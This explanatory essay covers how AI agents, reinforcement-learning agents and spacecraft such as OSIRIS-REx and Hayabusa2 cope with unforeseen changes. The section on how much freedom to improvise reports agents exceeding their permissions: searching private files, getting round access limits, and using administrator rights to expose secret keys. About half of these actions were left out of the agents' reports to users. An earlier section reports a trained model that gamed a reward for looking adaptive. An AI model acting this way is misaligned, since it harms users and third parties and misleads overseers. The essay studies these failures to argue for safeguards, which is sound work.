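| Task collection | Pairs | Ordinary version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless Terminals | 140 | 84% | 53% |
| TB-Lite | 118 | 64% | 38% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 87 | 56% | 40% |

Success on ordinary tasks poorly predicted success on changed ones. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini's success rate fell from 95% on ordinary tasks to 62% on changed ones, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's fell from 89% to 74%. A developer choosing between them by their ordinary scores would have picked GPT-5.4-mini, which did worse on the changed tasks.

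Failure to notice a problem explains only part of the drop. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised that something was wrong in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 found a working new approach in 78% of attempts and Grok-4.20 in only 47%. Grok-4.20 also repeated a failed approach at least once in 41% of attempts, compared with 10% for GPT-5.5.

Strong models made simple mistakes too. In one task, models had to count the lines in some log files that contained words such as "ERROR". The researchers had changed the text's encoding, so an ordinary search found nothing. In one attempt, GPT-5.5 treated the counts of zero as suspicious and repeated the search, but then reported that the words didn't appear. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini, in one of its attempts, inspected the raw bytes, identified the encoding and counted the lines correctly.

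Telling the agents exactly what had changed recovered 72% of the lost performance on average. So the agents struggled mostly to notice the change, identify it, and abandon a plan that depended on the old conditions. More reasoning helped some models. GPT-5.4-mini's success on changed tasks rose from 42% at low effort to 62% at high effort, but Kimi-2.6 did slightly worse at high effort than at medium.

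Training on changed tasks also helped. After Singh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 8,000 ordinary tasks, it solved 11% of the changed test tasks. When they replaced half of the training tasks with changed ones, it solved 28% to 29%. When they also made the model label each command with its purpose, such as inspecting or diagnosing, it solved 38%.

They then rewarded the model for trying new fixes after labelling a step as diagnosis or revision. The share of failures soon followed by one of those labels rose from 32% to 88%, but success on changed tasks fell to 25%. The reward depended on the labels and commands, not on whether the diagnosis was correct, so the model could look more adaptive without solving more tasks.

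### Slow learners and fixed strategies

Some agents adapt by trial and error. In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, Balloch (2024) studied agents that learn from rewards in NovGrid, a simple grid world with keys, doors and lava. After an agent has mastered a task, NovGrid changes a rule without notice. For example, a door that opened with a yellow key now needs a blue one.

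An agent that learned only by acting in this world, using a common method called PPO, needed 2.25 million steps to recover from the change of key. DreamerV2, which also learns a neural model of the world and practises inside it, needed 530,000 steps. An attempt could last at most 640 steps, so even DreamerV2 needed more than 800 attempts. Such learning may suit a warehouse robot that can fail repeatedly without serious harm, but it won't save a lander, which can't make hundreds of attempts.

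DreamerV2 did worse when lava became safe and opened a shorter route. It never found the shortcut, even after 2.5 million further steps. The old route still worked, and the agent's model kept predicting that lava was harmful, so the agent had no incentive to try the lava again. PPO's behaviour still varied slightly, which led it to the shortcut after about 139,000 steps. Balloch's system, which models the world with explicit rules, found it after 83,000 steps.

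Kejriwal, Thomas and Li (2026), in *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds*, tested which strategies would still perform well after a rule change if they could not learn. They ran tournaments between fixed strategies before and after changing the rules. Thirty strategies played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or betray each other, under 20 changes to the payoffs. Ten poker strategies played under five changes to the rules.

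In the prisoner's dilemma, always cooperating and always betraying were the least stable strategies, with average scores ranging from about 0.35 to 0.65 depending on the payoffs. Scores varied much less for tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, and for its variants. In poker, the player that acted at random had the highest average score under the changed rules. Kejriwal and colleagues suggest that rule changes can't systematically hurt a strategy that has no pattern. A strategy can therefore produce steady results even if it doesn't respond to the situation.

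The results depended as much on the type of change as on the strategy. Multiplying every payoff by 100 had no effect, but changes that reversed the players' incentives disrupted the whole tournament.

### What invented surprises can't show

In all these experiments, the designers chose the novelties. Singh and colleagues kept only tasks that were still solvable and changed one thing at a time. An agent that always keeps trying has an advantage in such a test, because persistence is always the right policy. The results can't show whether an agent would stop if the task became impossible or too dangerous.

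The size of the drop doesn't predict failure rates in real use either, because the researchers selected changes that would break a known solution, whereas many real changes are irrelevant to the task. GPT-5.5 rated 72% of the selected changes four or five out of five for plausibility, but a plausible change may still be rare.

The tests are better at exposing weaknesses than at proving that an agent can handle unforeseen situations. An agent that can't cope with a different text encoding probably can't cope with stranger changes, but passing every test shows only that it can handle the changes tested. A pass is more convincing in SAIL-ON, where teams separate from the agents' developers chose the changes, though its tests still cover only changes that someone thought of.

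### Five rules for acting

Designers can also give a machine a general rule for choosing between actions when it has no tested plan. Researchers have proposed several such rules, which can be combined.

One rule is to assume the worst about anything unfamiliar. The machine considers every explanation it can't rule out, works out the worst result of each action, and chooses the action whose worst result is least bad. The best argument for this is that some losses are permanent, so it's worth giving up some gains to avoid them. But if some remaining explanation makes every action fatal, the worst results are all equal and the rule can't choose an action. A machine that avoids everything unfamiliar also never learns which unfamiliar things are harmless. DreamerV2 missed the safe lava for a similar reason, though it wasn't following this rule.

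*Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, deals with uncertainty about the goal. It treats a stated goal as evidence of what the designers want, and as reliable only for the situations they had in mind. In its main example, a designer pictures terrain made of grass and dirt and writes a goal that rewards a robot for reaching a target, with a preference for dirt paths. The robot then meets lava. Read literally, the goal gives no reason to avoid it. The robot instead calculates

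P(true goal | stated goal) ∝ P(stated goal | true goal) × P(true goal)

where P(stated goal | true goal) is the probability that a designer with that true goal, thinking only of grass and dirt, would have written the stated one. A designer who hated lava and one who didn't mind it would have written the same thing, so the stated goal provides no evidence about lava. A cautious robot then goes around it.

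This approach is useful because the robot doesn't assume something is allowed just because the designer never mentioned it. However, the robot would also avoid a harmless new kind of paving for the same reason. If every route crosses something the designer never considered, the robot needs another way to choose.

A third rule is to defer to a mentor, such as a human operator or an older policy known to be safe. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), combine this rule with worst-case reasoning. Their theoretical agent plans for the worst of a set of possible models of the world, and a pessimism setting controls how many models it considers. It can also hand a decision to the mentor instead of experimenting. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never cause a kind of event that has not happened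 before. Its performance eventually comes close to the mentor's or exceeds it, and it asks for help less and less often.

The result shows that a cautious agent need not stay inactive forever, since it can learn from the mentor's choices. But the proof assumes that the set of models includes the true one, and an unmodelled risk puts that assumption in doubt. Deferring to the mentor also fails if the mentor is too far away, is busy with hundreds of other requests, or understands the situation no better than the agent does.

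A fourth rule is to prefer steps that the machine can undo and that reveal something useful. The classic argument for this, which the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made in 1974, is that an irreversible choice has an extra disadvantage because it removes the chance to act on what one learns later. A rover on uncertain ground can roll forward ten centimetres, measure how much its wheels slip, and roll back. An agent can delete a file it has just created, but it can't unsend an email. The rule fails when every important step is irreversible, or when a step only looks reversible.

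The last rule is to improvise towards the mission's purpose. Armies often tell officers the reason for an order so that they can act sensibly if the order no longer fits the situation. An officer who knows that a bridge matters because supplies have to cross the river can look for another crossing if the bridge is gone. The best argument for this rule is that a plan's purpose often remains valid after the plan has failed. The rule fails when the system misinterprets the purpose, or pursues it at the expense of things nobody thought to mention.

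### A rover that can wait and a lander that can't

Suppose a rover is stuck in unfamiliar soil and its software has come up with an escape manoeuvre that nobody has tested. The manoeuvre's chance of success is known only to be between 30% and 80%, and failure would end the mission. The rover has 100 days of work left. If it waits two days, engineers practising with a duplicate on Earth will find an escape that works at least 90% of the time.

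Waiting gives at least 88 expected days of work (0.9 × 98). Trying the manoeuvre at once gives between 30 and 80, so waiting is better even on the most optimistic estimate.

Suppose a lander's software has generated an untested plan for finishing the descent, and the plan's estimated chance of success is again between 30% and 80%. The normal descent has only a 10% chance because the lander's altitude estimate is wrong, and hovering until the fuel runs out has no chance. The untested plan is the best choice even if its chance of success is only 30%.

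| Rule | Rover | Lander |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the worst | Wait | Try the untested plan |
| Limit the stated goal to foreseen situations | Wait and ask what the designers want | Doesn't choose between the plans, but may justify giving up a lesser aim such as landing near the target |
| Defer to a mentor | Wait | Nobody can answer in time |
| Prefer reversible, informative steps | Wait | Test the engines if there is fuel to spare, then commit |
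| Improvise towards the purpose | Wait, since this protects the mission | Try the untested plan |

Under all five rules, the rover should wait. For the lander, the most cautious rule and the boldest one both favour the untested plan. The most cautious rule favours inaction only when the worst outcome of inaction is tolerable. But the agreement between the two rules depends on the lower limit of 30%, which no test supports. If the true lower limit were 5%, the most cautious rule would favour the normal descent.

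The rules disagree when the alternatives are closer. Suppose the lander also has a tested fallback with a 50% chance of success. Under the pessimistic rule, it uses the fallback, because 50% is better than the untested plan's worst case of 30%. Under a rule that uses the middle of the range, it tries the untested plan, because 55% is better than 50%. A third rule is to pick the option that could fall short of the other by less. The fallback could be worse by 30 percentage points and the untested plan by 20, so the lander again tries the untested plan. The rules can disagree because, under Knight's kind of uncertainty, the range doesn't show which of its values are more likely.

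A quick test would be most useful here. Suppose the untested plan is equally likely to have a 30% or an 80% chance of success, and a short engine burn would reveal which. The lander could then use the fallback, which has a 50% chance, if the burn showed 30%, and the untested plan if it showed 80%. Its overall chance of success would be 65%, the average of 50% and 80%. Without the test, its best chance is 55%, from using the untested plan. The burn is therefore worthwhile if the fuel it uses lowers the chance of success by less than 10 percentage points.

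Information is worth gathering only if it could change the decision. The same burn would have been useless in the earlier lander example, because the untested plan was the best choice at either end of the range.

### How much freedom to improvise

Engineers can't test in advance an action that a machine generates during a mission. Some take this as a reason to limit machines to actions that people have tested. Others object that this would leave a machine with no good option when none of the tested actions work.

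Schiaparelli supports the case for more freedom, because the inquiry believed the equipment on board could still have landed it. The terminal experiments also support this case, because agents that worked out what had changed and revised their approach completed many tasks on which the original solution failed.

*Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for tighter limits. The researchers gave AI agents simple computer tasks and simulated harmless errors, such as a missing file or web page, with no attacker involved. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs (65%), the agent did something they classed as unsafe at medium or high severity, such as searching private files, getting round an access limit or emailing a stranger. About half of these actions did not appear in the agent's final report to the user. The 406 successful runs without errors included only one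 unsafe action of medium severity and none of high severity.

In one run, an agent lacked permission to read a file. It searched the computer, found that it had administrator rights, and used them to print all the settings in its environment. The output included the secret value from the file and the researchers' own access key for OpenAI's service. The agent achieved the literal purpose of the task in a way no sensible user would have approved.

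The two groups partly disagree about what counts as success. Singh and colleagues give the example of a folder that has become read-only, and count it as adaptation if the agent restores write access and finishes the task. Jha and colleagues count changes to access controls as unsafe. Either view can be right, because a folder may be read-only by accident or because an administrator wanted to protect it. The error message may be the same either way.

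Inverse reward design suggests interpreting a request in light of the situation the user had in mind. A user who asks for a summary of a file probably assumes that the agent can read it, so the request is not evidence that the user would approve of using administrator rights to open it. The agent should ask first, because asking takes only a few minutes of the user's time, while a wrong guess could expose somebody else's secrets.

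Jha and colleagues found that five of the 13 unsafe behaviours they studied became more common in more capable OpenAI models, and that more reasoning did not reduce unsafe behaviour overall. The same skill lets an agent work around a broken command or a restriction. Stopping agents after a fixed number of steps prevented some unsafe actions, but greatly reduced the useful work they did.

How much freedom a machine should have to improvise depends mainly on what happens if it does nothing and who is harmed if it fails. The lander should have wide freedom in its last minute, because it will probably be lost anyway and nobody is nearby to be hurt by a failed attempt. An office agent should have much less, because it can usually wait and its mistakes can harm people who never agreed to the risk. A robotaxi blocking an ambulance is a harder case, because someone could die whether it waits or moves.

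Developers can test how a machine behaves while it improvises, even if they can't predict what it will invent. They would need to give it unfamiliar problems, some impossible, and record both whether it succeeds and whether it stays within its authority. The terminal study's success rates don't measure the harm an agent does along the way, and the study of meltdowns focuses on harm rather than how often agents recover, so an agent could do well in one study and badly in the other.

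## Preparing before launch for what cannot be listed

Ordinary contingency planning pairs each foreseen event with a response, such as using a timer if the altimeter fails. Planners can't do this for events they haven't foreseen, but they can give the machine resources to improvise with, such as spare fuel, a second sensor, another way of navigating or a way to back out. They can also settle in advance who will decide what to do and on what evidence. Two asteroid missions show how this works. Both spacecraft found on arrival that the surface ruled out their landing plans.

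### What OSIRIS-REx was built for

NASA launched OSIRIS-REx in September 2016 to collect at least 60 grams of material from the asteroid Bennu and bring it to Earth. The spacecraft would descend slowly, touch the surface briefly with a collecting head on a robotic arm, and back away on its thrusters.

Before launch, astronomers knew Bennu only from telescopes and radar. *The unexpected surface of asteroid (101955) Bennu* (Lauretta, DellaGiustina and colleagues, 2019) compares their predictions with what the spacecraft found. Most of the predictions were very accurate. The predicted average diameter was 492 metres and the measured one was 490, and the predicted rotation period was right to within a hundredth of a second. But astronomers had expected the largest boulder to measure 10 to 20 metres. It is 58 metres long, and about 200 others are longer than 10 metres.

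The designers of OSIRIS-REx misinterpreted a correct measurement. Loose sand warms and cools faster than solid rock, and Bennu's surface changed temperature quickly enough to suggest grains averaging less than a centimetre. The spacecraft's instruments later confirmed the thermal figure. *The science from asteroid sample return missions* (Tasker, Connolly and Tachibana, 2026) describes a likely explanation from a similar asteroid, Ryugu, where most boulders are so porous that they stay at about the same temperature as their surroundings. Radar had also suggested that Bennu's surface was smooth. According to *How asteroid Bennu caught NASA's OSIRIS-REx spacecraft by surprise*, the designers also relied on the example of Itokawa, an asteroid with plains of gravel between its boulders.

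Burns and Lauretta (2025), who managed the project and led its science respectively, explain in *OSIRIS-REx Operational Key Decision Points* how these expectations shaped the design. The collecting head could take in grains of up to 2 centimetres. The spacecraft had to come down within 25 metres of a chosen point, because the team expected many safe areas of that size. The largest hazard-free areas on Bennu turned out to be only 4 metres in radius. If a spacecraft barely met the requirement, with 98% of attempts ending within 25 metres and errors following a bell curve in each direction, it would hit a circle of 4 metres' radius in only about one attempt in ten.

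In January 2019, within weeks of entering orbit, the spacecraft photographed particles flying off the surface. The team had searched for small moons during the approach and found none, and nobody had expected Bennu to shed material. The plan had included boulders but misjudged their range, whereas it had not accounted for particle ejection at all.

### Cameras in place of the laser

OSIRIS-REx was supposed to guide its descent with a lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light. The software would take two measurements and correct the course with a formula that engineers had fitted to Monte Carlo simulations. Over Bennu's boulders, the measured distance would jump, as it did for HAKUTO-R at the crater rim, and nobody could predict the resulting corrections.

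The spacecraft had an alternative to the lidar only because the lidar's delivery slipped during development, which led the project to add a backup called Natural Feature Tracking. This software works out the spacecraft's position and speed by comparing where landmarks appear in camera images with stored maps, and the boulders that spoil lidar readings make good landmarks.

The method needed very detailed maps. Getzandanner, Berry and colleagues report in *Small-Body Proximity Operations & TAG* that the team redesigned its survey flights to pass over candidate sites at 1 kilometre, and then over the two favourites at 620 and 250 metres.

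Engineers also wrote new software that could call off the attempt. They had calculated that the spacecraft might tip by as much as 25 degrees on contact and then hit a boulder as it fired its thrusters to leave. They uploaded a hazard map of each site, marking the places where this was too likely. During the descent, the software kept predicting the point of contact. The spacecraft would back away if that point lay in a marked area when it reached an altitude of 5 metres.

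### Four planned decisions and several others

Before launch, the team identified four decisions that would be hard to reverse: where to collect the sample, whether to proceed with the rehearsals and the collection, when to stow the sample in its return capsule, and whether to release the capsule at Earth. Lauretta and Burns would make them with advice from a board, and a senior NASA official would have to agree.

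The choice of site came down to two places, Nightingale and Osprey. Nightingale had more fine material, but the chance of an abort there was a little under 8%, about ten times the chance at Osprey. If *N* and *O* are the chances of collecting enough material once the spacecraft touches each site, Nightingale was the better choice for a first attempt if

0.92 × *N* > 0.992 × *O*

If *O* was 80%, for example, *N* had to be more than about 86%. Most of the board trusted the model that favoured Nightingale's fine material. A minority thought any contact would probably collect enough, in which case Osprey was better. Lauretta and Burns chose Nightingale.

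The team had meant to make the second decision before the first rehearsal, but the camera navigation was new, so they waited until they had seen it work. The first rehearsal, in April 2020, took the spacecraft to about 60 metres above the surface. The pandemic then delayed a computer restart, and a second rehearsal would push the first attempt from August to October. Some people wanted to go straight to the surface and rely on the automatic abort. But an abort at 5 metres would fire the thrusters at the site and might disturb it, which would force a move to Osprey. The project held the second rehearsal in August and descended to about 40 metres.

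The particles required a decision that nobody had planned. Leaving orbit as a precaution would have taken time that the team needed for mapping. Navigators used the images to put upper limits on the particles' number and energy, and found that a strike was unlikely and would probably do little harm, so the spacecraft stayed in orbit. The navigation team peaked just after the discovery, at more than 35 full-time equivalent staff.

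### Soft ground and a jammed flap

On 20 October 2020, OSIRIS-REx touched Nightingale within a metre of its target. The surface gave way, and the collecting head sank by up to half a metre. Mission scientist Kevin Walsh said later modelling gave the top layer a density of about 0.4 grams per cubic centimetre, less than half Bennu's average. The thrusters threw up a wall of debris that could have damaged the spacecraft. The mission didn't depend on the ground supporting the spacecraft, because the plan was to leave straight after contact.

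Two days later, images showed plenty of material in the head, but also a rock wedging open the flap that was supposed to keep the material in. More escaped each time the arm moved. This had never happened in extensive ground tests.

The team had planned to weigh the sample by spinning the spacecraft with its arm extended. The measurement would have a standard deviation of 15 grams. They had agreed to lean towards stowing the sample if the measured mass was above 80 grams. A reading of 80 grams would be 1.33 standard deviations above the required 60, giving about 91% confidence that the spacecraft had collected enough.

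Spinning the spacecraft to measure the sample would now have thrown out more of it, so project leaders cancelled the measurement and stowed the head early, without knowing how much they had. Burns and Lauretta add that nobody had the models or test experience to predict how a second attempt would go with the flap open. The capsule landed in Utah in September 2023 with 121.6 grams, just over twice the requirement.

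Preparing for the stowing decision still helped, even though its main measurement had become unusable. The people responsible had already agreed on what they needed to know and whose consent they needed, so they could spend the time judging the images.

### Hayabusa2 at Ryugu

The Japanese space agency JAXA had a similar surprise a few months earlier. Its spacecraft Hayabusa2 reached Ryugu, an asteroid about a kilometre across, in June 2018. The spacecraft was designed to land within 50 metres of its target, so it needed a flat area 100 metres wide, but Ryugu had none. According to JAXA's *Schedule change for the touchdown* (2018), a boulder taller than about 50 centimetres could hit the spacecraft's body or solar panels, and the widest area without such boulders was about 20 metres across.

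In the first rehearsal, in September 2018, Hayabusa2 stopped its descent at 600 metres and climbed back by itself. *Hayabusa2 mission status* (Tsuda, Saiki and colleagues, 2020) explains that Ryugu reflected so little light that the lidar, with its settings at the time, failed to measure the altitude.

JAXA postponed the October touchdown until the following year and added rehearsals. In one, Hayabusa2 dropped a target marker, a reflective ball 10 centimetres across, and the rehearsal showed that the spacecraft could hold its position relative to a marker to within about a metre. The original plan used a marker only to cancel sideways drift during the final descent. Engineers had already prepared a method of steering to a point at a set distance from a marker on the ground, for a later landing beside an artificial crater. They adapted it for the first landing.

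The final site was a circle with a radius of 3 metres. JAXA's *The touchdown site* puts the maximum guidance error at 2.7 metres, which left 30 centimetres to spare. Engineers tilted the spacecraft by 10 degrees to gain another 10 centimetres of clearance above the rocks. They also programmed four checkpoints below an altitude of 45 metres, and the spacecraft would abort if it failed to meet set conditions at any of them. It touched down in February 2019 with an accuracy of about 1 metre.

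In April, Hayabusa2 fired a copper projectile into Ryugu to expose material from below the surface. The team debated whether to land again, since losing the spacecraft would also mean losing the first sample. They went ahead in July, and the landing succeeded. Hayabusa2 brought back 5.4 grams of material, more than 50 times its minimum of 0.1 grams.

### What the preparations cost and when they fail

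OSIRIS-REx had enough margin on its sample to absorb the leak. Its margin on accuracy came largely from work during the flight, when navigators learned to model tiny forces such as the pressure of sunlight. This work depended on having enough people. Getzandanner and colleagues report that the project originally planned a small team, like that of a Mars orbiter, but enlarged it after a review about two years before launch. A numerical margin for unknown risk can help managers decide how much protection to provide, but the spacecraft can use only physical reserves. Each margin also protects only one quantity. For example, spare fuel would not have helped a sampling head built for 2-centimetre grains to collect solid rock.

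A second method is most useful when it rests on different assumptions from the first. Lidar guidance needed fairly smooth ground and camera guidance needed visible landmarks, so Bennu's boulders made lidar guidance unworkable but gave the cameras landmarks to use. Ingenuity had trouble over featureless sand because its camera navigation had little to track. Hayabusa2's sampling horn was supposed to fire a projectile to stir up material, but its tip also had teeth that could lift pebbles if the projectile failed. A second method requires extra equipment and testing, and it may not be able to run alongside the first. OSIRIS-REx's computer could not run both kinds of guidance at once, so neither could be used to check the other during the descent.

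The hazard map and the redesigned Hayabusa2 landing were possible because engineers could change the software in flight. Each change needs new tests and can introduce a fault, as probably happened with Waymo's school-bus software. A software update also could not have closed the flap or enlarged the opening in the collecting head.

Time to observe was probably the most valuable preparation at both asteroids. OSIRIS-REx spent almost two years at Bennu before touching it, and Hayabusa2 spent eight months at Ryugu. HAKUTO-R's late change of landing site left its team less time to study the terrain. Long observation is expensive and tiring. During one survey, OSIRIS-REx's controllers sent three or four urgent navigation updates a week for 16 weeks. Planning for each phase began 12 weeks ahead, which made large changes slow. Observation also reveals only what instruments can detect from a distance,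 so two years of pictures did not show how soft Bennu's surface was.

Engineers can also key a response to a lost function instead of its cause. Before many OSIRIS-REx manoeuvres, controllers sent a corrected set of commands at the last moment. A storm, a station outage or a failed software test could stop the correction from arriving, and the spacecraft would respond in the same way to all of them. For each manoeuvre, engineers chose one of three responses in advance:

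- Carry out the earlier version of the manoeuvre, if that was safe.
- Skip the manoeuvre, if staying on the current path was safe.
- Enter safe mode and fly away towards the Sun, if both of the others could end in a collision with Bennu.

Hayabusa2's aborted rehearsal shows the advantage of responding to the loss of a function, whatever the cause. Its engineers had not prepared the lidar for such a dark surface, but the spacecraft only had to detect that it had no altitude measurement. Such responses require a lot of analysis, and triggering one can delay a mission. An escape from Bennu could have delayed OSIRIS-REx by up to eight weeks, though the spacecraft never had to make one. These responses fail when software doesn't detect the loss, as happened on Schiaparelli, which always had a calculated altitude, even when the figure was absurd.

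Exercises prepare the people who run a mission. Yabuta (2017) describes how Hayabusa2's scientists practised choosing a landing site on an invented asteroid called Ryugoid before the spacecraft reached its target. They worked out properties such as the asteroid's shape and temperature from simulated observations. They held a mock decision meeting in 2017, and at the real one, 109 participants reached a conclusion in a day. Controllers rehearsed descents on a simulator that combined equivalents of the spacecraft's electronics with a computed asteroid. NEC, which wrote procedures for this training, says that it revealed all kinds of unforeseen problems and oversights.

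An exercise is more useful if the organisers keep the problem secret, because a team that knows which fault is coming practises only the repair. Preparation takes a lot of work. Hayabusa2's touchdown manual, for example, has around 20,000 lines, according to NEC. But organisers can hide only problems they have thought of, so the exercise tests how a team investigates and decides more than whether it knows the right answer.

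Staged exposure means approaching a danger in steps, with a chance to retreat and learn after each. Hayabusa2 went from 20 kilometres to 5 kilometres, then to 851 metres, and later to 55, 22 and 12 metres before it touched Ryugu. Each descent required 20 to 40 trained operators and carried some risk. The method fails when the last step differs in kind from the others. Two rehearsals over Bennu tested the navigation, but the team could learn only from contact that the sampling head would sink into the surface. Similarly, a robotaxi company that starts with ten cars would not learn from them that hundreds could overwhelm its remote assistants.

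### How much was luck

Both missions succeeded, so they can't show how often the same preparations fail. Their teams also had some luck. OSIRIS-REx's navigators found the particles in long-exposure images taken to photograph background stars. The alignment between its cameras and star trackers was much steadier than engineers had predicted, and navigation would probably have suffered otherwise. No preparation dealt specifically with the debris from the soft surface. The large sample doesn't settle the argument over Nightingale, since no spacecraft has touched Osprey.

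Camera navigation is the hardest case to judge. If the lidar had arrived on time, OSIRIS-REx would probably have reached Bennu without the wide-angle cameras that the backup needed, which could not be added after launch. The project was lucky that the supplier was late, but it also chose its backup well, because a second lidar from another supplier could have solved the delivery problem but would have been useless over the boulders.

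Hayabusa2's landing method likewise came from preparation for something else. Engineers can make this kind of luck more likely. When choosing between backups of similar cost, they should prefer the one that shares the fewest assumptions with the main method, even if the only problem they can foresee is a late delivery.

### Without months of analysis

At Bennu, people spent months deciding to replace the lidar and choosing a site. In the last minutes of the descent, the spacecraft was more than 320 million kilometres from Earth, so a signal took about 18.5 minutes each way. Its software only had to decide whether to touch the surface or back away, and it relied on human analysis already on board, including a map of that site.

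The invented moon probe has six minutes and no such map. An AI agent working in an office has more time, but often nobody is watching. The preparations transfer to them unevenly:

| Preparation | Moon probe during descent | Office AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | Works at once if the surprise uses up something the probe has spare | Backup copies make a wrong deletion reversible |
| Second method | Works if the software can tell when to switch | A separate check can confirm a result before the agent acts on it |
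| Changeable software | Too late, though engineers can use it during the cruise | Developers can correct later runs |
| Time to observe | Almost none, unless the probe first enters orbit | Usually available, because the agent can read before it writes |
| Response to a lost function | Works without people | Works, for example by deleting nothing while backups are unavailable |
| Exercises | Help designers find weaknesses before launch | Help developers find weaknesses before release |
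| Staged exposure | Impossible once the probe can't climb back | The agent can start with permission only to read |

Margins and responses to lost functions are the most dependable preparations for the probe. A second method is less dependable because the probe's software would have to choose between instruments in seconds, a choice that took people months. If the probe can carry enough fuel, a few weeks in orbit would probably help more than refining its descent software further, because they would bring human analysis back into the mission.

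### Guidance for systems outside their design domain

Developers of autonomous systems increasingly have to argue in advance that their system will stay safe when conditions go beyond its design. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, from the University of York (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), sets out eight stages for building such an argument. The seventh covers operation outside the operational design domain, which the guidance describes with an "operational domain model". The July 2026 edition mainly revised the advice on verification, so this stage is largely unchanged since 2022.

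Developers first describe what the system might meet outside the domain and analyse the hazards. They then show that the system can recognise the boundary, allowing for poor sensors. For example, a drone built for winds of up to 15 kilometres per hour might treat 12 as its limit. Developers also check each handover of control. Hawkins and colleagues warn that a driver can take around 35 seconds to steer steadily after taking over from an automated car. Finally, developers choose a "minimum risk strategy" and verify that the system follows it.

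That strategy can be a return to the domain, a handover to a person or a general set of behaviours like safe mode. According to the guidance, developers may need principles or rules of thumb to cover every situation, which comes close to preparing capacities. By the guidance's own account, the analysis behind the strategy can deal only with aspects of the outside world that "can be imagined".

A larger difficulty is that the probe's dusty moon can meet every condition in the domain, so software that checks whether the probe has left the domain would not start the minimum risk strategy. Inside the domain, the safety argument depends on developers having identified the hazardous scenarios. Osborne and Hawkins argue in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* that developers must be more confident that they understand all possible hazardous scenarios beforehand,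 because they can't rely on a person to handle unexpected events. That is a sensible aim, but Bennu's team had studied its target for years and still did not foresee the particles, the soft ground or the jammed flap.

Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) note in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* that SACE encourages simulation with scenario coverage but gives little guidance on how to do it. SACE also leaves out managing systems after release and the extra problems that arise when several systems work together, so a queue of robotaxis waiting for help falls largely outside its scope.

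Developers could close part of the gap by basing the minimum risk strategy on which functions the system has lost. If the probe's software is written to respond when it has no trustworthy altitude, it can respond to the dust whether or not the dust lies outside the design domain.
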